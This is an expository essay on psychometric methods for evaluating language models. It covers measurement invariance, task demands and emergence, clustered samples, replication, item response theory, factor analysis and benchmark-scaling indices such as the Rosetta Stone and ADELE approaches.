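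Most of the evidence suggests that personality questionnaires don't measure anything stable in a model in its ordinary state. Jung and colleagues' results are the most serious, because a developer who picked the model with the lowest sexism score might have chosen one that wrote more biased reference letters. The result for Qwen3 leaves open the possibility that the largest models will describe themselves more accurately, but one model out of 12 is weak evidence.

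Developers have less reason than employers to rely on questionnaires, because they can test a model on the job itself as often as needed, while employers have to judge applicants before they have done the job. Yet Contreras collected 9,000 answers from each model on how it described itself and only 100 replies to test how it behaved.

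## When can a model's score be compared with a person's, or with another study's?

Suppose that a model and a group of people both average 4 out of 5 on a questionnaire for conscientiousness. They are equally conscientious only if a 4 means the same thing for both. Measurement invariance is the condition under which it does. For a single item, psychologists describe the link between score and construct with an equation:

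x = t + kz + e

Here x is the score and z is the respondent's level of the construct. The intercept t is the expected score when z is zero. The loading k is how many points the score rises when z rises by one, and e is random error, which averages zero.

If the loading is 1 for everyone but the intercept is 2 for people and 3 for models, a person and a model with z = 1 have expected scores of 3 and 4 respectively. The scores differ by one point even though the person and the model have the same level of the construct. Many models tend to agree with every statement on personality questionnaires, which raises the intercept of forward-keyed items.

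Unequal loadings cause more confusion because the distortion depends on z. If the expected score is 2 + z for people and 3 + 0.5z for models, a model with z = 1 scores half a point more than an equally conscientious person. At z = 2 they score the same, and at z = 3 the model scores half a point less.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, use a definition that Meredith gave in 1993. A test is measurement invariant if

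F(x | z, g) = F(x | z)

where F is the distribution of scores and g is the group. Two respondents with the same z must have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists also use weaker versions, which permit fewer comparisons.

| What is the same in both groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|
| Which items belong together (configural invariance) | Whether the construct has the same parts |
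| Loadings as well (metric invariance) | How strongly the construct is related to other things |
| Intercepts as well (scalar invariance) | Average levels of the construct |
| Error as well (strict invariance) | Averages and the spread of raw scores |

Researchers cannot observe z, so they estimate the equation from answers to several items and test whether its parameters differ between the groups. Finding a difference is more informative than finding none, because the test can miss contamination. If contamination made every question easier for a model to the same degree, the estimated parameters would not differ and the model would appear more able.

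Models have mostly failed tests of whether their scores on personality questionnaires can be compared with people's. Sühr and colleagues found in 2023 that factor loadings for models differed substantially from those for people. Peereboom and colleagues could not compare loadings because the items did not form comparable groups in the models' answers.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, created a "twin" of each person by showing a model that person's answers to other questions, then had the twin complete a Big Five questionnaire. One of the four models, Gemma-4-31B, reproduced the questionnaire's five groups of items however much information about the person it was given. The others did so only with some prompts. No model matched people's factor loadings under any prompt, and the loadings of more than half of the items differed significantly.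 On a second questionnaire, though, even the people's answers did not form five clear groups.

A test item can measure different things in different groups, as in Zhang and Ma's anchoring task, which asked about the number of countries in Africa. People who don't know the number have to guess, so an anchor can influence their answer. Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, 99.95 per cent of the time, so the question tested its knowledge of geography rather than its susceptibility to anchors.

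If a model's average score matches people's, that is weak evidence that the test works the same way for both. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues note that people's average trait scores in one sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. When half the items for each trait are reverse-scored, a model that always gives the same answer scores 3, which is within that range.

### Knowing something and showing it

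Infants stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they may understand that unsupported objects fall. They still drop their favourite toys, perhaps because they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists would say that the infants have the competence, the underlying ability, but that something else limits their performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should make the same allowance for machines.

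Adapting a test to a subject's limitations can also support the conclusion that a difference in ability is real. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language because its vocal tract might be the only thing preventing it from speaking. It learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that it lacked the ability itself.

Firestone, writing about image recognition, recommends three ways to make a comparison fair: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For a language model, this could mean capping its reasoning, making people answer at once without notes, or replacing a practice session with examples in the prompt.

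In one comparison of grammar, people seem to have done better than models because they had more practice. Lakretz and colleagues tested both on nested sentences such as "The dogs that the farmer beside the gates feeds bark", where each verb has to agree with a noun some way back. People had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) reports that when Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. This does not show that models know more grammar, since people can know the rules and still lose track of long sentences because their memory is limited.

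Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways in which researchers unfairly hold models to human standards. One is to conclude that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something else may have caused the failure. The model and the people may have received unequal instructions, or the model may have had too little computation. For example, an experimental model had to complete a sentence about glow sticks that were too big for some jars by filling in what was too big. It preferred "jars" after a few internal steps and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Interference may also cause a failure, as memorised answers do in grokking.

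The other unfair standard, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's method because people use a different one. A network with a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person adds that way. Storing a huge table of sums doesn't count as being able to add, because the network fails on sums that aren't in the table.

Without some limit, this argument could excuse any failure. A researcher who blames an extra demand should be able to remove it and see the model succeed, as Webb and colleagues tried to do by letting GPT-4 count with code. Whether a demand is extra also depends on how the researcher defines the ability being tested, as in the dispute over the transparent bag.

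Researchers can also overestimate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses anthropofabulation, Buckner's term for scoring a nonhuman against an inflated idea of human competence. For example, people later failed half of Ullman's supposedly trivial story changes. A human baseline guards against this error, but it needs careful design. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people, unlike programs, get tired when they repeat a task many times. A very long test may therefore partly measure people's stamina.

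### How extra demands can make an ability seem to emerge

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that extra demands tend to lower small models' scores most, so they can distort comparisons between small and large models. They distinguish demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while turning the sums into a story adds a demand, because the model also has to interpret the story.

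Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and no post-training. They measured each of four abilities in two ways. For judging which of two sentences is grammatical and for predicting the last word of a passage, they followed Hu and Levy in comparing reading the model's probabilities with asking it a question, which is more demanding. For digit matrices and reflection problems, they compared choosing an answer with writing one.

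Models generally did better on the less demanding versions. The gap was smaller in larger models, significantly so for every ability except reflection, but the Pythia family mostly did not fit this pattern. Hu and Frank also tested a 7-billion-parameter model on digit matrices and word prediction at ten points in its training. On both tasks, the ability appeared earlier in training when the less demanding version was used.

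Guessing may explain part of the gap on the digit matrices. A weak model is sometimes right by luck when it picks from a list, but almost never when it has to write the digits. The grammar test avoids this problem because both versions have two options, but its trend was only just significant (p = 0.046). Word prediction gives the clearest evidence, because neither version has options to guess from and the p-value is lower (0.005).

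Such demands could produce sharp emergence. Suppose a model answers correctly only if it has the ability and can also handle the test's format, and the two are independent. Its score is then the product of the two probabilities.

| Model | Chance of having the answer | Chance of coping with the format | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Medium | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Large | 80% | 60% | 48% |
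| Largest | 90% | 95% | 86% |

The ability seems to appear in the large model, although even the small one has the right answer more often than not. Replacing exact match with a more forgiving metric might not reveal this, because a model that misunderstands the question may write something unrelated to the answer. The curve records a real change, but in how well the models handle the format. Anyone who claims that an ability emerges at a certain size should therefore test it in at least two formats, one of them as undemanding as possible.

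### A thousand answers are not a thousand people

A psychologist who tests 1,000 people can estimate the average of the population they came from and how much its members differ. A researcher who collects 1,000 answers from one model can't estimate either for language models in general, because they have sampled only one model. If the answers have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of their average is 1/√1000, or about 0.03, but this shows only how precisely the researcher knows that model's average answer to that prompt.

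Testing several models helps, but answers from the same model resemble one another. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite a formula by Kish for this problem in surveys:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of answers per model and ρ measures how alike a model's answers are, from 0 to 1. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers they are worth. With ten models, 100 answers from each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, so the 1,000 answers are worth about 20. The true standard error is seven times what a naive calculation gives. Collecting 100,000 answers from the same ten models would still leave the researcher with the equivalent of about 20.

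Correcting for the clustering of answers within models is unreliable when a study covers few models. Didenko and colleagues note that the usual corrections need about 50 clusters, which here means 50 models. With 11 to 20, a test that should give false positives 5 per cent of the time gives them 8 to 12 per cent of the time. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) uses 50 models, treating each as one respondent to 45 questionnaires. But even 50 models may amount to fewer than 50 independent cases if some share a parent model or much of their training text.

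Claims about variation also depend on the unit of analysis. People's answers vary mainly because people differ, whereas one model's repeated answers vary because of random sampling, and most of that variation disappears at temperature 0. Anyone who concludes from repeated answers that a model's opinions are less diverse than the public's is comparing noise within one respondent with differences between many. It would be fairer to compare repeated answers from one model with repeated answers from one person, or different models with different people.

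Giving one model many characters to play does not fully solve the problem. When many people estimate a quantity, their errors partly cancel out, and the average is often very accurate. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, cites an experiment by Aher and colleagues in which simulated people failed to reproduce this effect. The simulated people all drew on one model's knowledge, so their errors were not independent.

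Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, found that changing the temperature and random seed produced too little variation, so they created it in another way. For each simulated respondent to a survey about product recommendations on Amazon, they chose one question at random, filled in a random answer, and had the model answer the other questions one by one with all the earlier answers in the prompt. Responses from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 generally met the usual criteria for validity, although Llama 2 fell short on one.

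This is the most favourable result for human questionnaires among these studies, but the method partly explains it. The model continues as a satisfied customer would if the random answer is a 7, and as a dissatisfied one would if it is a 2. The correlations show that the model can predict which opinions go together. That is relevant to Li and colleagues' question about psychological reasoning, but it does not show that any of the models has an attitude to Amazon.

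### Comparing one study with another

Psychologists can repeat an experiment with new people from the same population. Repeating a study of a closed model requires the same version of the model, which the company may have changed or withdrawn. An update can also spoil a single study. In Lin's example, researchers measure a model before and after a treatment, and the company updates the model in between without announcing it. The researchers may then attribute the effect of the update to the treatment.

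The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Tang and Kejriwal warn that the studies they reviewed rely heavily on OpenAI's GPT family and that their findings may not replicate with other models. Their tables list 21 studies, of which 20 tested a GPT model and 14 tested nothing else. Even ten studies finding the same bias in GPT-3 would be evidence about only one system. Tang and Kejriwal recommend testing at least ten models, including open ones.

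*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) replicates a study by Tao and colleagues and shows which kinds of finding carry over from one study to another. The original study used ten survey questions to place five GPT models and 107 countries on a map of cultural values. The replication used the same questions with 12 models from several developers and 88 countries. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all fell in the half that favours self-expression over survival, as the GPT models had.

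The exact positions were much less secure. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other. Nguyen and Ahmad measured this fragility for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across wordings) / spread between models

If the three spreads are 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0, the ratio is 1.1, and noise outweighs the differences between models. Noise outweighed these differences in 49 of 117 cases. The ratio is a useful warning, but it depends on which models are in the study. Adding one very unusual model would increase the spread between models and lower every model's ratio, without making any model's answers steadier.

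Human baselines differ between studies too, as GPT-4's varying rank on the Divergent Association Task showed. Even so, a reviewer should usually combine the differences between model and human scores rather than the models' raw scores. For example, one model might score 70 per cent in a study where people score 60, and another might score 80 per cent in a study where people score 85. The second model has the higher score, but perhaps only because its test was easier. Subtracting the human score corrects for this if the two groups of people were similar.

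Recording only whether a model did better or worse than people loses still more information. In Tang and Kejriwal's tables, an upward arrow means "better than or equivalent to" human performance, so the five-sentence stories that raters found no more creative than people's get the same mark as GPT-4's higher originality scores.

Selective reporting can distort any combined result. Testing a model costs little, so a researcher can try dozens of prompts and temperatures and publish only the combination that produces an effect. If there is no real effect, 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of producing at least one significant result. Tests on the same model are not independent, so the real figure is probably lower, but a reader who sees only the published result cannot calculate it.

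### The same ratings for different reasons

A successful replication can also mislead if it uses the same items as the original study. Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between people's and GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues reworded 30 of these scenarios, changing a few words, or sometimes one letter, in ways that greatly changed the meaning. They had 374 people rate either the original or the reworded set from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both sets. The table shows average ratings before and after the change.

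| Original and new wording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him; to shave him | −2.94; 0.48 | −3.90; −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats; to kill rats | −2.78; 1.24 | −3.96; −1.59 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners; rightfully convicted ones | 2.60; −1.35 | 3.86; 3.81 |
| Trying to find an expensive briefcase's owner; its key | 3.36; −0.47 | 3.64; 3.74 |

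On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded ones, the correlations were 0.46 to 0.64. Between the two versions, people's ratings changed by an average of 2.20 points and the models' by 0.42 to 1.25. One of the models, Centaur, is a version of Llama that its developers had trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. It did about as well as the ordinary Llama.

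A high correlation on the original scenarios was easy to achieve. People's average ratings were all either below −1.9 or above 2.3, so any rater who could tell good deeds from bad ones would have had one. Many of the reworded scenarios fall in the middle, where agreement is harder to achieve, which probably accounts for some of the drop in correlation. It does not explain why GPT-4o-mini condemned shaving an elder almost as strongly as shaming him. The model apparently responded to the familiar wording rather than the act.

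Unlike the people, the models also saw examples of rated scenarios first, which may have nudged them towards extreme ratings. None of the four models is recent, so the experiment doesn't show whether current ones would notice the changed words. Even so, researchers who had used only the original items could not have distinguished a model that judged acts as people do from one that recognised typical descriptions of them.

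### How much evidence does a comparison need?

According to Lin, whether scores can be compared depends on the claim being made. The dual-validity framework combines two questions that psychologists often treat separately: what a score means, and what conclusions a study's design allows. Like Lin's workflow, it requires more evidence for bolder claims, and it also covers claims about more than the model. For example, a claim that a model simulates anxious people requires evidence that its responses match data from such people, even when the prompts are reworded. Claiming that the model helps explain human anxiety requires evidence about the processes inside it.

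The two questions are linked because a model's output is often both the measurement and the result of an experiment. Lin describes work by Gui and Toubia, who told a model that a product cost $8 instead of $5. The model seems to have inferred that other prices had changed too, and simulated demand at first rose with the price. A more reliable measure of demand would not have helped, because the model had in effect received a different treatment from the one intended. Explaining the experiment to the model produced a plausible demand curve, but the explanation may also change how the model answers.

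The framework's main strength is that it matches the evidence to the claim. Schröder and colleagues' results refute the claim that GPT-4o-mini can stand in for people, but they don't undermine a description of how it rates 30 scenarios. The framework is less helpful for deciding how much evidence is enough, since it sets no thresholds. It also lists next-token prediction as a threat to validity, because the model doesn't produce its answers by the psychological process in question. Millière and Rathkopf would object that a model could predict tokens by many internal methods, including general ones. Lin partly meets this objection by recommending new constructs for models that keep the role of a human construct without assuming the same mechanism.

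Sühr, Dorner and colleagues take the stricter view that measurement invariance is necessary for any valid comparison between populations, and that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop new ones. Requiring full invariance is too strict. A model at temperature 0 has almost no random error, so it would fail Meredith's definition merely because it is more consistent than people. Comparing averages could still be sound, since that requires only equal loadings and intercepts. If only a few items work differently for the two groups, researchers can compare the groups on the remaining items, provided that those still cover the construct.

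Researchers can sometimes rank models even when the models' individual scores are unstable. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios with two acceptable choices and measured how often each model chose, for example, the more secular one. Changing the role, topic, language or temperature could shift scores by more than 20 per cent of the scale, but the models stayed in broadly the same order. A researcher could therefore conclude that one model makes secular choices more often than another, but not that a model is "60 per cent secular".

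Even a stable order does not prove that the test measures values, because a stable response bias would also produce one. An order that is stable under one kind of change may also not be stable under another. Didenko and colleagues cite a study that compared models' value profiles on a questionnaire with those in their free-text replies. The median rank correlation between the two within the same model was 0.04.

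The strict position is right about the boldest claims, such as "GPT-4 is more agreeable than the average person". That claim is about z, and it has little support without evidence on loadings and intercepts. A claim about x, such as "GPT-4 solved more of these problems than these students", requires only a fair test. The table lists what two studies, or the human and model halves of one study, must share for each kind of conclusion.

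| Conclusion | What the results must share |
|---|---|
| A model solves more of these problems than people do | Items and scoring rule, with comparable instructions, practice and time |
| A model has more of a construct than people do | All of the above, plus equal loadings and intercepts on most items |
| One model scores higher than another | Items, prompts, settings and scoring rule, with a recorded version of each model |
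| Several models keep the same order across tests | The same models and the same construct; average scores may differ |
| An ability emerges at a certain size | The same training recipe and the same task demands at every size |
| An effect such as framing occurs in both studies | The same contrast between two conditions; average scores may differ |
| Models vary less than people | The same unit, either separate respondents or repeated answers from one |
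| A pooled result holds for language models in general | The same construct and measure of effect, many unrelated models, comparable human baselines, and a report of every setting tried |

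## Can results from many tests and models be placed on one scale?

Many pairs of models have no test in common. Once the best models all score close to 100 per cent on a benchmark, often within a few years or even months, it no longer separates them, and researchers move to harder ones. Examination boards have a similar problem when they compare students who sat different papers. Two tools from psychology help. Item response theory places the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people answering them on one scale. Factor analysis looks for a small number of abilities that could explain scores on many tests.

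### Steady growth on two items

In item response theory, the probability P that a respondent answers an item correctly is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(q − b)))

where q is the respondent's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A respondent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance. Suppose that three models have abilities of 0, 1 and 2, and that two items both have a difficulty of 1.

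| Ability q | Chance of success, a = 4 | Chance of success, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The models improve by one unit at each step. A researcher who used only the first item would conclude that the ability appeared suddenly, while one who used only the second would see gradual improvement. Both would mark answers as right or wrong, so the difference here comes from the items rather than the metric.

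Real benchmarks differ in steepness too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fits a curve of this kind to each benchmark in its capabilities index. Where the curve is steep, a small gain in general capability raises the score a lot, and models soon reach the top. Benchmarks with shallower curves can separate models over a wider range of capability.

The formula can also put two tests on one scale if some models have taken both. Suppose a = 1 and all the questions within a test are equally hard. Model A gets 50 per cent on an easy test and 12 per cent on a harder one, so the harder test is 2 units above the easy one on the scale. Model B took only the harder test and got 50 per cent. Its ability is therefore 2 units above A's, and it should get about 88 per cent on the easy test.

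Once researchers know how difficult each question is, they don't have to give every question to every model. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes adaptive testing, in which a program updates its estimate of a model's ability after each answer and uses the estimate to choose the next question.

The numbers on such a scale are partly a convention. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ability has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every q and b changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every q and b while halving every a. A researcher could even stretch the scale unevenly and still fit the same answers equally well by changing the shape of the curves. Item response theory therefore can't show that a model's ability really grows at a steady rate, but it can show that success on one item rises more abruptly than success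 on others as the same models improve.

The formula also assumes a single ranking of models. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that a model with a higher q has a higher predicted chance of success on every item, even when items differ in steepness. That prediction is wrong if one model is better at programming and another at history. LSIRM gives each model and item a position in a shared space, and adjusts the prediction by the distance between the model and the item.

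### How many abilities are there?

Factor analysis can test whether one number is enough. In its simplest form, it treats a respondent's score on test j as

x_j = k_j g + e_j

where g is an ability that all the tests share, k_j is the test's loading on it, and e_j is everything specific to that test, including error. Suppose that all the scores have the same spread and two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8. Their correlation should then be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and g explains 81 per cent of the variation in scores on the first test (0.9²) and 64 per cent on the second. Among people, scores on very different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. A general factor, which psychologists call general intelligence, explains 40 to 50 per cent of the variation.

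Burnell, Hao and colleagues looked for such factors in language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), as did Ilić and Gignac in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023, revised 2024). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) is a more recent analysis.

| | Models | Tests | Result | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
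| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning | 82% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor, and a weaker one for knowledge and reading | 65.6% (general factor only) |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | One dominant component | 90% |

The percentages don't show which description is best, since a few similar tests are easier to summarise than many varied ones. The evidence for Burnell and colleagues' three factors is also shaky. Their statistical model scored 0.70 on an index of fit where researchers usually want at least 0.95. A second method, better suited to small samples, produced nearly the same groups of tasks, but it used the same 29 models. On the reasoning factor, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11, while 26 of the other 27 models scored between −0.60 and 0.61. The factor may therefore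 mostly describe how two closely related models differed from the rest.

However, a single overall score would hide a trade-off in their data. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling, the prediction of ordinary text (−0.50).

Ilić and Gignac had expected four separate abilities below the general one, based on a standard theory of human intelligence: reasoning with new problems, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. That model failed to give a usable solution. They settled on a model with a general factor and a combined factor for knowledge and reading, which they adjusted to fit the data. All 12 tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, well above the human figure. This is partly because some tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, which reduces the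 effect of chance on the scores. But the six shortest tests still had an average correlation of 0.63.

### Intelligence or achievement?

A general factor shows that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, but it doesn't show why. Ilić and Gignac distinguish intelligence, the capacity to solve new problems, from achievement, the knowledge and skill acquired through training. They call their factor "artificial general ability" to leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement.

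On this evidence, achievement explains the factor at least as well as intelligence does, and the tests could hardly have distinguished the two. Two of the three tests of reasoning with new problems consisted of school mathematics, and none used pattern puzzles like Raven's matrices. A model could do well on the whole battery because it had learned a lot of school and university material.

Near-copies of the same model can also produce a factor. Suppose developers make 50 variants of each of two models. The first model's variants all score about 40 per cent in mathematics and 45 in history, and the second's about 70 and 75. Across the 100 variants, the two subjects correlate almost perfectly, although the researcher has observed only two independent cases. If the second model had happened to be worse than the first at history, the correlation would have been close to −1.

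To exclude likely copies, Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models from a public leaderboard to 591 by removing models with similar names and the same number of parameters. Less strict filtering, which left 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results. Obvious copies are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of these results, but names don't reliably show which models share an origin. Two models with different names may both be Llama with some extra training.

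Even models with no common ancestor could show a general factor. Developers who can afford more parameters can usually also afford more training, which raises scores in history, law and arithmetic together. The general factor correlated with the number of parameters, at 0.54. A sample of children aged 5 to 15 would show a similar pattern, because the older ones have had more schooling in every subject. If developers also train on much of the same web text, their models will tend to learn the same subjects, and the more thoroughly trained ones will score higher in all of them.

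The tests also overlapped. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, so a model that handled MMLU's format poorly could have scored lower on all nine. Scores on the three tests of specialised knowledge, which covered subjects as different as ethics and medicine, correlated at 0.98 or 0.99.

### Forecasting one test from others

Overlap between tests can be useful for forecasting even if nobody knows what causes it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used it to predict abilities that other researchers had called emergent. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight public benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. None of the models had been trained further after pre-training.

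They first applied principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the variation. The first component captured nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97 per cent. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmark scores, the second gave more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflected programming.

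Next, they related these components to training computation. For model m in family f,

S_m ≈ θ_f × log(C_m) + ν_f

where S_m stands for the model's components, C_m is its training computation, and θ_f and ν_f differ between families. One family may need far more computation than another to reach the same capability. Within most families, the first component followed this line closely.

Finally, they fitted a curve for the task they wanted to forecast:

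accuracy ≈ 1/(1 + exp(−(β·S_m + α)))

This has the same form as the formula for a test item, but it uses a weighted sum of the components instead of a single ability. It also lines models up by capability instead of size, so a jump that came at the same capability in every family would still be visible. In a large mixed sample like Sun and Wang's, that jump could disappear if it came at different sizes in different families.

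Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four BIG-Bench tasks from Wei and colleagues' list: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. By default, they fitted the curves to the 47 models with no more training computation than the smallest Llama 2, then used them to forecast the results of 30 stronger models. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the computation limit to a quarter of that level because too many of the 47 models had nearly perfect scores. They also left GSM8K out of the benchmarks used to predict arithmetic because including it might have made the forecast too easy.

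The forecasts closely followed the rise in accuracy on all four tasks, often from models that were only slightly better than chance. Errors were much larger when the researchers predicted accuracy from training computation instead. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions held up. In a separate test, they used weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent on tasks that take many steps, though this test had only one or two held-out models per benchmark.

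This is good evidence that these abilities were predictable, but it doesn't show that they were gradual. The fitted curves were smooth but could still be steep, like the curve for the item with a = 4. The method also predicts a model's score on one test from its scores on others, so someone has to build and test the model first. To forecast the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet, researchers must extrapolate its components from earlier models in its family, which adds another source of error. The comparison with computation also somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the simpler forecast ignored differences in efficiency between families.

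### Stitching benchmarks together

Principal component analysis works best when every model has taken nearly every test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had only 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They therefore used a version of the item formula with whole benchmarks in place of items:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

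Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its slope, which is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty. Setting the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the scale. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks.

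When a benchmark saturates, it stops providing much information, and harder ones take over. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model 4 units above the difficulty scores 98.2 per cent and a model 5 units above it scores 99.3. That one-unit gap is almost as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but it changes the score by only about one point, which a few badly written questions could hide. The newest benchmarks have the opposite problem, because most models score close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

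The index assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is false but consider useful. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula explained 81 per cent of the variation on average. But the errors were systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The overall ranking could mislead a user who mostly needs one of these skills.

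The 179 respondents include no people, so a capability of 2.65 has no direct human equivalent. Ho and colleagues offer an indirect one based on a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. The time horizon rose with capability (C_m) roughly as exp(3.69 × C_m). By this formula, it doubles with each extra 0.19 units of capability, and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to a nearly 50-fold increase. The fit was good, but it doesn't place people on the scale, because it uses their working time to measure the tasks rather than their scores on the benchmarks.

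### Rating what each question demands

Factors and indices both depend on which models are sampled. Burnell and colleagues found three abilities, and within months Ilić and Gignac found one general ability in a different sample, although they also used different tests. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this dependence by rating the questions instead. The team's *ADELE technical blog*, written after Nature published the study in 2026, argues for defining a moderate number of basic capabilities in advance rather than discovering them from scores.

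The 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, fields of knowledge such as natural science, and two other sources of difficulty: how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus ratings of five people.

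To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues use only questions rated at least as high for this demand as for any other. They then fit a curve of the model's success rate against the level of demand, and define its ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters had an ability of 4.3 and got 62 per cent of the science questions right. Adding 500 copies of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40 per cent, but its ability would stay at 4.3.

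The scales have no upper limit, but a test can still have too few difficult questions to measure a strong model. OpenAI's o1 solved 84 per cent of the whole set, and few questions were hard enough to show where it would start to fail. The reported abilities above 5 depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. When fitting the curve, the researchers added an artificial point with no successes at level 20 and gave it half of the total weight.

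The ratings can predict whether a model will solve a particular question, which a single index cannot do. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on the 18 ratings and a measure of how easily the answer could be guessed. They scored the program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model solved than to one it failed, so random guessing would score 0.5. The program averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained instead on the full text of the questions predicted equally well on familiar kinds, slightly worse on new tasks (0.79) and much worse on new benchmarks.

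### Would the scale mean the same for people?

Demand ratings describe a question regardless of who answers it, so in principle they could apply to people too. But the study tested 15 language models and no people, and the same level may not be equally hard on every scale. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a false-belief story might be level 4 for reasoning about minds, yet many six-year-olds can solve such stories, and far fewer would pass a level 4 question on natural science.

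*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to fix this by tying the levels to people's success rates. If a share p of the world's population could answer a question, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

With B = 10, for example, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3. The same level on different scales then corresponds to the same share of people. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world on these questions, so the researchers start from the results of people who did take the tests and use a language model to adjust for how they differ from everyone else. The scale's link to human performance therefore depends partly on a model's estimates. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) instead estimates difficulty from the items themselves, without using any group of test-takers.

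Anchoring the levels to people doesn't establish measurement invariance, because a question can be easy for people and hard for a model. For example, moving the blank cell in Lewis and Mitchell's digit matrices helped people slightly and hurt GPT-4 badly. In the item formula with a = 1, that made them about 0.3 units easier for people and 1.5 units harder for GPT-4. No single value of b fits both, so a scale that included these puzzles would rank GPT-4 above or below the average person depending on where the blank was.
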